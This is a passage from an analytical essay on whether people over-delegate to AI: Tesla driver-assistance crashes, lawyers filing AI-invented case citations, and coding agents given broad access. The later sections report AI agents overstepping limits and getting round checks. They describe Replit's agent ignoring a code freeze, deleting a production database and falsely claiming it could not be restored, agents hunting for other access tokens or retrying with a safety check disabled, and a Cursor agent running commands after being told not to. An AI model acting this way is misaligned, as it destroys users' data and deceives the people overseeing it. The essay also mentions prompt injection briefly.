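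The abstract of the underlying study, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, reports samples of 200 Super Cruise users and 202 users of each of the other systems. Samples of that size give each percentage a margin of error of several points, far too small to explain the gap between Nissan's users and the rest. The researchers thought the systems' design contributed to the gap, but they cautioned that different kinds of people buy these cars and that the findings may not generalise. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Super Cruise allows hands-free driving under some conditions, while the Tesla and Nissan systems in IIHS's research required hands on the wheel, so a Super Cruise user who felt comfortable letting go of the wheel was sometimes doing what the manufacturer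 permits.

A driver can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still watch the road. Drivers' reports of the system shutting off are a somewhat better sign of behaviour. In Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving*, 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not restart. Both systems lock out drivers who ignore repeated alerts, although some of these users may have been describing a technical fault.

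These figures suggest that more than a few unusual drivers treat Level 2 cars as self-driving. They do not refute the typical-user version of the willingness brake, because most Autopilot users and nearly nine in ten ProPILOT users did not say they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Super Cruise users were the only group in which a majority said they were, and that majority was slim.

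### Full Self-Driving and the Fairfield crash

When NHTSA analysed Autopilot, it set aside crashes involving the beta version of Full Self-Driving, a different product. It has since opened two investigations of Full Self-Driving. One, opened in October 2024, concerns poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, after nine incidents in which two people were injured and one died. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to Marquette (2026), in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

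The other investigation opened in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million vehicles. It concerns traffic violations such as running red lights, entering opposing lanes, and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. By December, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports that might be relevant.

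Both investigations are mainly about what the software does and how well it warns the driver, rather than about drivers who looked away. A watchful driver whose car suddenly pulls out against a red light may have no time to stop it. In the checking test, the software's mistakes raise *p*, and mistakes that come without warning also lower *d*, the share of errors that a supervisor can catch. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to say, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately.

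There is less doubt that an attentive driver could have helped in the Fairfield crash of 13 October 2026. The Tesla's driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Police had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 after an earlier fatal crash and marked the area with cones, flares and flashing lights. The Tesla drove into the closed area and hit an occupied patrol car from behind. According to Hindustan Times, two officers were seriously injured and later left hospital, and the 22-year-old driver was unhurt.

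When Digital Trends covered the crash later in October, the main evidence that the software was on was still the driver's unconfirmed word, and the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The car's data logs could settle the matter. If the software was driving, Fairfield is a clear case of a system with far more autonomy than it could handle, and the monitoring also failed to stop a sleeping driver in time. If it was off, he fell asleep while he was supposed to be driving, as people did long before driver assistance existed. Even if the software was on, whether he chose to sleep or nodded off against his will would matter for the willingness brake.

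There are other reports like the one from Fairfield. A US congressman cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers in a complaint to the Department of Transportation. In June 2024, a Tesla hit a police car parked at the scene of a fatal crash in Fullerton, California. The Tesla's driver said he had been on his phone with the car in "self-drive" mode, but police did not confirm that either.

### The Katy crash and the 30-second window

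A driver's account of a crash can be misleading. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver-assistance system had been engaged, and early news reports described the crash that way. Three days later, NHTSA announced that it was investigating. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), NHTSA had by then opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use. About two dozen deaths were reported in those crashes.

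Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, gave a different account. He said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph in a residential area, and was still pressing it after the crash. Tesla had an interest in saying so, but in July NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

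The Katy driver took over from the software and accelerated, so the crash did not happen because he left the car to handle something it couldn't. Anyone who in June had counted the crash as evidence against human caution would have had to withdraw it in July.

Federal statistics include many crashes that are just as ambiguous. Manufacturers have to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. When NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, it found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car, on average, less than a second before the first impact. A rule that counted only systems still engaged at impact could miss such crashes.

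But a car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. A driver could turn the software off, drive attentively for 25 seconds and then hit something, and the crash would still fall within the window. The window could also include a crash in which the driver was watching carefully and another car ran a stop sign. Knowing that the software was engaged during the window does not establish where the driver was looking, whether there was time to react, who caused the crash, or whether the driver had already taken over.

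The right-hand column of the table shows roughly how much this matters. Of the 510 crashes from federal reports, NHTSA attributed 82 to the other vehicle, judged 50 to be unrelated or to lack full Autopilot engagement, and could not classify 65. These three groups make up 39% of the total. Only 68 crashes, or 13%, were the frontal kind that most clearly suggests an inattentive driver. The true share involving inattention could be higher, because NHTSA also saw signs of disengaged drivers in the other categories, and for many of these crashes it had to rely largely on Tesla's own descriptions.

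In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) identified three deadly crashes in federal records that list one of the two systems as engaged. To show that a driver had stopped supervising the car, investigators would also need to know when the hazard came into view, what the driver was looking at, and when the driver braked or steered. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of this in its investigation of traffic violations, including how the car classified the driver's attention starting 30 seconds before each violation. The public sees only redacted versions of the crash records, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a driver ignored the road or had no chance to react.

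## Lawyers who file invented citations

Legal filings are a clearer test of human caution than driving or programming. A lawyer with an AI-written brief usually has hours or days to look up every case before filing, while a driver who looks up too late may have a second or two to correct the car. In US federal courts, a lawyer who files a brief also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Afterwards, anyone can check whether a cited case exists, so there is much less doubt about what went wrong than in most car crashes.

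### How a language model invents a case

An American case citation has a fixed form: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, the court and the year. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It has processed many citations in training, so it can fill in the form with plausible names and numbers whether or not they match a real case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court cases involving invented citations, made this point in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He added that no lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers can only find out whether a citation is real by checking it.

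A model could in principle respond that it has no suitable case to cite. Models often don't do this, and one explanation is that developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing, since a model that always guesses will get more answers right than one that abstains when uncertain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this tendency using existing multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. These were mostly small, cheap models using little or no reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a brief will contain an invented case.

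### What looking up a case catches

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, divide citation errors into five kinds:

- The case does not exist.
- The volume and page belong to a different case from the one named.
- The page number is wrong.
- The quotation does not appear in the case.
- The case does not support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

A search of a legal database exposes errors of the first two kinds. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the same research, reports that an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every nonexistent citation and 97.1% of the mismatched names. Anyone can also search by hand. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

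Looking up each case is therefore a cheap check that catches almost all invented cases, but it catches a much smaller share of invented quotations and holdings. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A lookup alone would have caught only about half of these errors, well short of the 85% assumed earlier for the lawyer with the $40 database search. The true share may be even lower, because courts presumably notice an invented case more easily than a misdescribed one. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

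Still, a lawyer who has found the case usually has its text open, and searching it for a quotation takes seconds. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer, but lawyers had to do that before AI existed.

### From Mata to Flycatcher

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a name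 similar to that of a real but unrelated case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*.

Few lawyers had much experience with ChatGPT at the time, so the original filing is weak evidence that people ignore known risks. The lawyers' refusal to withdraw the citations is stronger evidence, and the judge found that they had consciously avoided learning the truth. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a May blog post about the database.

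A lawyer who cited *Mata* in his own defence later made the same kind of mistake. He represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a toy company's trademark suit. This account comes mainly from Judge Failla's February 2026 ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later a co-defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of errors, including at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the words he had quoted. He replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He also asked the other lawyer to check his corrected draft, and falsely claimed to have told the court about the problem. The other lawyer then told the court.

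Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to explain why she should not penalise him. In July, he replied that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*. He supported this with a sentence that he attributed to the *Mata* ruling, but it came from a law firm's article about the case. Failla concluded that AI had generated the quotation, and told him that every lawyer must know how to verify that a case exists.

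In August, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, he submitted a third document with a false citation, a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49". There is no such case, and the volume and page lead to an opinion about a criminal conviction. He had meant a real *Himmelstein* case, which he and the other parties had cited correctly in earlier filings.

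At the hearing he testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI tools but had not checked the citations himself. He knew of a bar association library with public access to Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of case law, but "didn't have the time" to go there. When Failla asked how a quarter of his cases had turned out to be nonexistent, he corrected the figure to 14 of the 60 cases cited.

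On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct. She found that he had acted in bad faith because he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI in this way would produce faulty citations. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 in fees and costs requested by the lawyer who had reported the errors. According to National Law Review (2026), she reduced the fees by 10%, largely because Affable's lawyer practised alone and had limited ability to pay.

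His three rounds of AI review were a poor check because the tools could make the same sort of mistake as the software that wrote the brief, so *d* in the checking test was low. By August he also knew that *p* was high and another false citation could bring a heavy penalty. Checking *Himmelstein* would have taken him almost no effort, since the correct citation was in the brief he was replying to. Lack of time might explain the first filing, but nobody had ordered him to submit the third.

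Failla disbelieved much of the lawyer's testimony, so his real reasons are uncertain. A lawyer who keeps doing this under direct threat of sanctions is probably unusual, but he is not the only one. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which one side's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. That side kept citing nonexistent cases after its opponent noticed, including in a reply brief that acknowledged "a serious error", and the total reached 23.

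Another case looks similar but is weaker evidence. In a New York suit brought by LiveVideo, invented citations continued after a $10,000 penalty and a referral of the company's lawyer for possible discipline. In June 2026 the judge awarded the defendants $85,056, according to National Law Review. But the lawyer had let other people file documents under his name, and the judge regarded the suit as part of a years-long campaign of abusive litigation. A litigant who files in bad faith may not care whether the citations are real, so the case is poor evidence of how cautiously people use AI.

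### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, a business school, began the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation but sometimes an argument or an exhibit. He generally leaves out cases in which one party merely accuses another, but he includes some judicial decisions where the use of AI is alleged but unconfirmed. He also leaves out fake citations with no connection to AI. The database cannot contain false citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

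Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026. In October 2026 Demir put it at 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November.

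The number of new cases each quarter has started to fall. This is more informative than the running total, which can only go up. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth quarter up to 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

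Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions, because the most recent quarters are the most likely to be incomplete. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. He had found only 712 cases by late December 2025, so he must have added about a quarter of those 944 after that.

Decisions also come months after the filings they concern. The *Flycatcher* ruling counts as a case from early 2026, but the brief that led to it dates from June 2025. A drop in decisions may therefore partly reflect what lawyers were doing and which models they were using months earlier.

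The count in Britain was still rising quickly in the autumn. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases, which grew from 76 in early September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), to 100 on 28 October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Some of this increase might also come from older decisions being added, and the list is small compared with Charlotin's.

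Of the 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June 2026, about 60% involved pro se litigants (people conducting their own cases) and about 40%, or roughly 420, involved attorneys, according to UNC Law Library. The pro se cases are poor evidence that people ignore known risks. Liu and colleagues note that pro se litigants often don't know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial databases, which hold some decisions that free ones do not. Lawyers are trained to check citations and usually have the means to do so.

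Government lawyers and judges have made the same mistake. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which partly relays a Bloomberg report, describes two US Justice Department lawyers whose filings contained false citations. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi who had issued an order containing a nonexistent appeal decision, made-up passages of legislation and statements by people who did not exist. The district court said that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone onto the record. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) also mentions an Oklahoma state judge who admitted that an order he drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two nonexistent cases.

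These judicial errors are rare in the record, but they are harder to correct before they take effect than errors in briefs. The other parties' lawyers can find an invented case in a brief before the judge relies on it, as a co-defendant's lawyer did in *Flycatcher*, but nobody has the same chance to check a judge's order.

### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

If models stopped inventing cases, lawyers could safely check less. Liu and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether this was happening across eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against Westlaw and a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did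 not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. They did not count misquoted or misdescribed cases, so the true error rates are higher.

The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, a statistically significant increase.

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's best rate, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. In the earlier example of the lawyer's brief, checking was worthwhile until the rate of invented citations fell to about one in 300, and the best model in this study had a rate of one in 81.

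Newer models also put more citations into each document, so the lawyer has more to check, and the cases they cite are more obscure. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited in more than 500 other decisions, so a lawyer might well have recognised it. For one GPT-4o model, the figure was 105.

The study shows that a lawyer could not have assumed in 2025 that a newer model would be more reliable than an older one. It does not refute Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent decline, because it includes no models from 2026. It also does not cover paid versions of ChatGPT or specialised legal software, though other researchers have found errors in legal research products too.

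### What lawyers say when they are caught

The argument against the idea that human caution limits AI autonomy depends partly on the premise that many people hand over too much despite warnings. Lawyers who file invented citations often have to explain themselves to a judge, so their accounts of what they knew are unusually well documented. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer formally explained or apologized. The explanations include ignorance, haste, and misplaced trust in a colleague or a product.

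Ignorance, if genuine, does not support the premise. A California lawyer fined $10,000 by an appeals court in September 2025 said he had not known that AI models often invent legal sources. Better information might have made him check. But this excuse has become less believable over time. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes a law librarian who was surprised that people were still making the mistake after so much news coverage. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the mistake has continued despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Publicity does not prove that a particular lawyer knew the risk, but a lawyer who did know has an obvious reason to deny it, so the record probably overstates how common ignorance is.

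Lawyers most often blame their assistants. A Florida lawyer who was handling an appeal without pay hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief, then read and filed it without looking up the cases. He said he did not realise it contained AI-generated material. A Texas lawyer said much the same about his law clerk's work. If both were telling the truth, they failed to supervise a person but did not knowingly trust an AI system. The AI's work still reached the court unchecked, but these cases are weak evidence on whether people ignore warnings about AI.

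Lawyers' trust in a product can be evidence for or against the premise that people give AI systems more autonomy than the systems can handle. A Louisiana lawyer said that she had tried to verify her citations but had mistakenly used an AI-assisted version of Westlaw instead of its ordinary database. A lawyer in Washington, DC, who had used an AI product from Lexis without trouble, admitted, "I failed to heed the warning provided by Lexis and did not double check". That admission directly supports the premise, and it is credible because it made the lawyer look worse.

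Lawyers who say they had no time to check AI's work generally knew that it needed checking. Lawyers in Michigan told a court that they normally verified everything AI contributed to their research. Their internet connection failed as a midnight deadline approached, and they missed false text that AI had inserted in descriptions of several cases. They knew the risk and had a sensible procedure, but it failed under pressure. An Indiana lawyer with a three-day deadline is a weaker example. He said he had no time to review a draft carefully, but his paralegal had written it, so he may not have been thinking about AI at all.

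Apart from *Flycatcher*, the clearest support comes from the case of another Louisiana lawyer, whom a federal judge sanctioned in May 2026. He had used Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The Straits Times reports that he asked Claude to correct them and then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer had believed the corrected version was accurate, although he knew Claude had invented quotations in the first draft.

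## Developers who let coding agents act without approval

Software is comparatively easy to test and restore, so programmers have better reasons than drivers or lawyers to let an AI system work unsupervised. Whether they delegate too much depends largely on what the system can access. In the best-documented losses, it had access to a live database that an organisation depended on.

### What a coding agent can touch

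A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that edit files and run commands on a computer. The model receives the output of each command and then issues the next, until it finishes the task or the user steps in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, and found that each user request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

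An agent can generally do whatever its user could do by typing commands on the same machine. That often includes using access tokens, which work like passwords and let a program control an online service. With the right token, an agent can change a company's website, delete its servers or erase its customer records.

The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the mistake affects. Developers usually test changes in a "staging" copy of their software, separate from "production", the live version that customers use. They also keep source code in version-control software such as Git, which stores earlier versions, so they can normally reverse a bad edit in seconds. However, they cannot recover a deleted production database unless somebody has a backup that the same command did not delete.

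Agents increasingly do riskier work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on fixing code fell from 33% to 19%.

### Approving, isolating or letting the agent run

A developer can supervise an agent through approval prompts, which show each proposed action and wait for the user to accept or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default setting required approval for every file write and shell command, though in August 2026 the company began making an automated reviewer the default. Prompts prevent the user from starting a long task and walking away. They work only if the user reads them and can tell what the command will do, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93%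 of them.

The developer can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the computer and usually from the internet. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Somebody also has to review the work before it goes live. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) quotes an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's production database.

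A developer can also turn approvals off and let the agent run on a machine with ordinary access. Anthropic warns that turning approvals off can have destructive results and that people should do it only in isolated environments. The option's name includes the word "dangerously", so a developer who selects it by name has seen at least a brief warning.

By the checking test, letting a coding agent act without approval can be sensible in a sandbox, but it is usually over-delegation on a laptop that holds the password to a company's live database.

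### How often developers skip approval

Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

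Anthropic thinks that as people get used to the agent and auto-approve more, they are mostly changing how they supervise it rather than giving up supervision. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch.

The interruption figures are weaker support for Anthropic's view than they appear, because they group users by experience and don't isolate sessions with approvals off. If 40% of experienced users' turns came from auto-approved sessions that nobody interrupted, and users interrupted 15% of their other turns, the overall rate would still be 9%. So the users who interrupt may not be the ones who auto-approve.

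Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also applied to experienced users, they were correcting or informing the agent in about 3% of turns. Few people would watch all of a turn that lasted more than 45 minutes, as one in 1,000 did in early January. The longest turns later became somewhat shorter.

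Individual users may not have become more trusting, either. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, while more cautious people used it less. The original default also required approval, so part of the rise may come from users who had always wanted to give the agent more autonomy but took a while to change the setting.

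Most importantly, the percentages don't measure whether a session was isolated, whether the agent could access valuable data, or whether the user read the finished code before using it. An auto-approved session on a disposable copy of a project counts the same as one on a live server. The figures show that approving every action is far from universal among heavy users, but not how many of those users were over-delegating.

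More recent figures suggest that the practice is widespread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at least once bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that exempt some commands from approval. Anthropic considers many of those rules so broad that they are practically equivalent to allowing any command, so some people who have approvals turned on barely use them. Anthropic used these figures to argue for its new default.

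### Errors in Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. They include an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database. The company has published several examples adapted from the log:

| Situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code | Deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
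| It hit a login error during a task | Searched the computer for other access tokens |
| A user told it to "cancel my job" | Found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post the script on an outside website |
| A deployment failed an automatic safety check | Tried again with the check switched off |

Anthropic calls this pattern overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps the user never authorised. The company distinguishes this from honest mistakes, in which an agent wrongly treats a shared resource as its own or a live one as a test. An agent can also do harm through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic also lists the possibility of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said it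 did not then see in practice.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked two agent errors that could have been very expensive. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and prepared deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

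The log is useful evidence of how agents fail, but not of how often they do. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for testing its reviewer, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous and somebody to notice and record it. The examples show that a harmful command can look like ordinary problem-solving, which makes it harder for a user to spot.

### Replit and the ignored code freeze

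In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, an online service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests, to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to make no further changes, so the agent acted against his instructions. But the freeze did not remove the agent's ability to change the database, and no approval step stopped the deletion. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible.

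The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data. But Lemkin found that the rollback worked, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss could have been permanent.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and announcing a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. The case suggests that caution achieves little when a user can express it only as an instruction. It is weak evidence that users lack caution, because Lemkin had tried to limit the agent's autonomy.

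### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and ended up losing his course platform. He explains how this happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything listed there. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

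The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating them all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but by then it had created some duplicates. He told the agent to identify and delete only those.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. The agent then wrote that it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

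The command deleted the servers, the network, and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for faster support from AWS, which found a copy he could not see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev had given the agent enough access to destroy production, and had let it run Terraform commands instead of reviewing each plan and running them himself. Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it destroys anything, but the command that night skipped this step. Grigorev does not say in his account whether Claude Code's own approval prompts were on. The agent deleted far more than the duplicates he had asked it to remove, but it did not violate a prohibition.

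The separate setup that Claude recommended would probably have prevented the loss. If the data was worth $20,000 to Grigorev and his students (an invented figure), paying $10 a month for the separate setup would have been worthwhile as long as it prevented more than one such loss every 2,000 months.

Grigorev's case is fairly strong evidence that people give agents too much control despite warnings. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and he had already seen something go badly wrong that evening. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs all destructive commands himself.

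### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and the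 backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

When customers arrived the next morning to collect their cars, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that Railway had since recovered the data.

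Crane had not knowingly given the agent access to production. He says he did not know what the token could do, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that the company did offer narrower tokens but concedes that it was not obvious which one to choose. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but not one made through the route the agent used. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company has since added the same delay to that route so that an "overeager agent" can't wipe out data with one command.

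Crane says the agent broke its safety rules, and quotes a "confession" in which it listed them. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. The main rule it quoted forbade destructive Git commands, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. Still, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it had apparently been told never to guess. Its error closely resembles the search for spare tokens in Anthropic's log.

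Crane did not know how powerful the token was, so the case is weak evidence that he ignored a known risk. A more cautious company would have kept a recent backup elsewhere, but many customers might reasonably have expected the host's own backups to survive.

### Missing approvals and excessive access

Of these cases, DataTalks.Club comes closest to being a problem of missing approvals, because Grigorev let the agent plan and carry out changes that he had the skill to review. In the other two, the more obvious problem was access. Lemkin's agent could change production data during a freeze, and Crane's could use a token that gave access to the whole account. In the post, Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

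An approval prompt might have saved the PocketOS database, because a request to delete a volume during routine work should look suspicious. But the command identified the volume only by a long code, and a hurried developer could have made the assumption the agent later described, that the deletion would affect only staging. Grigorev read the agent's proposal to destroy resources and found it reasonable. To catch the mistake, he would have had to look at the list of what Terraform was about to delete.

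Serious harm also happens when users approve actions manually. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. An AI model graded the sessions. The share among all sessions is presumably much lower, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

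Product restrictions can fail too. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

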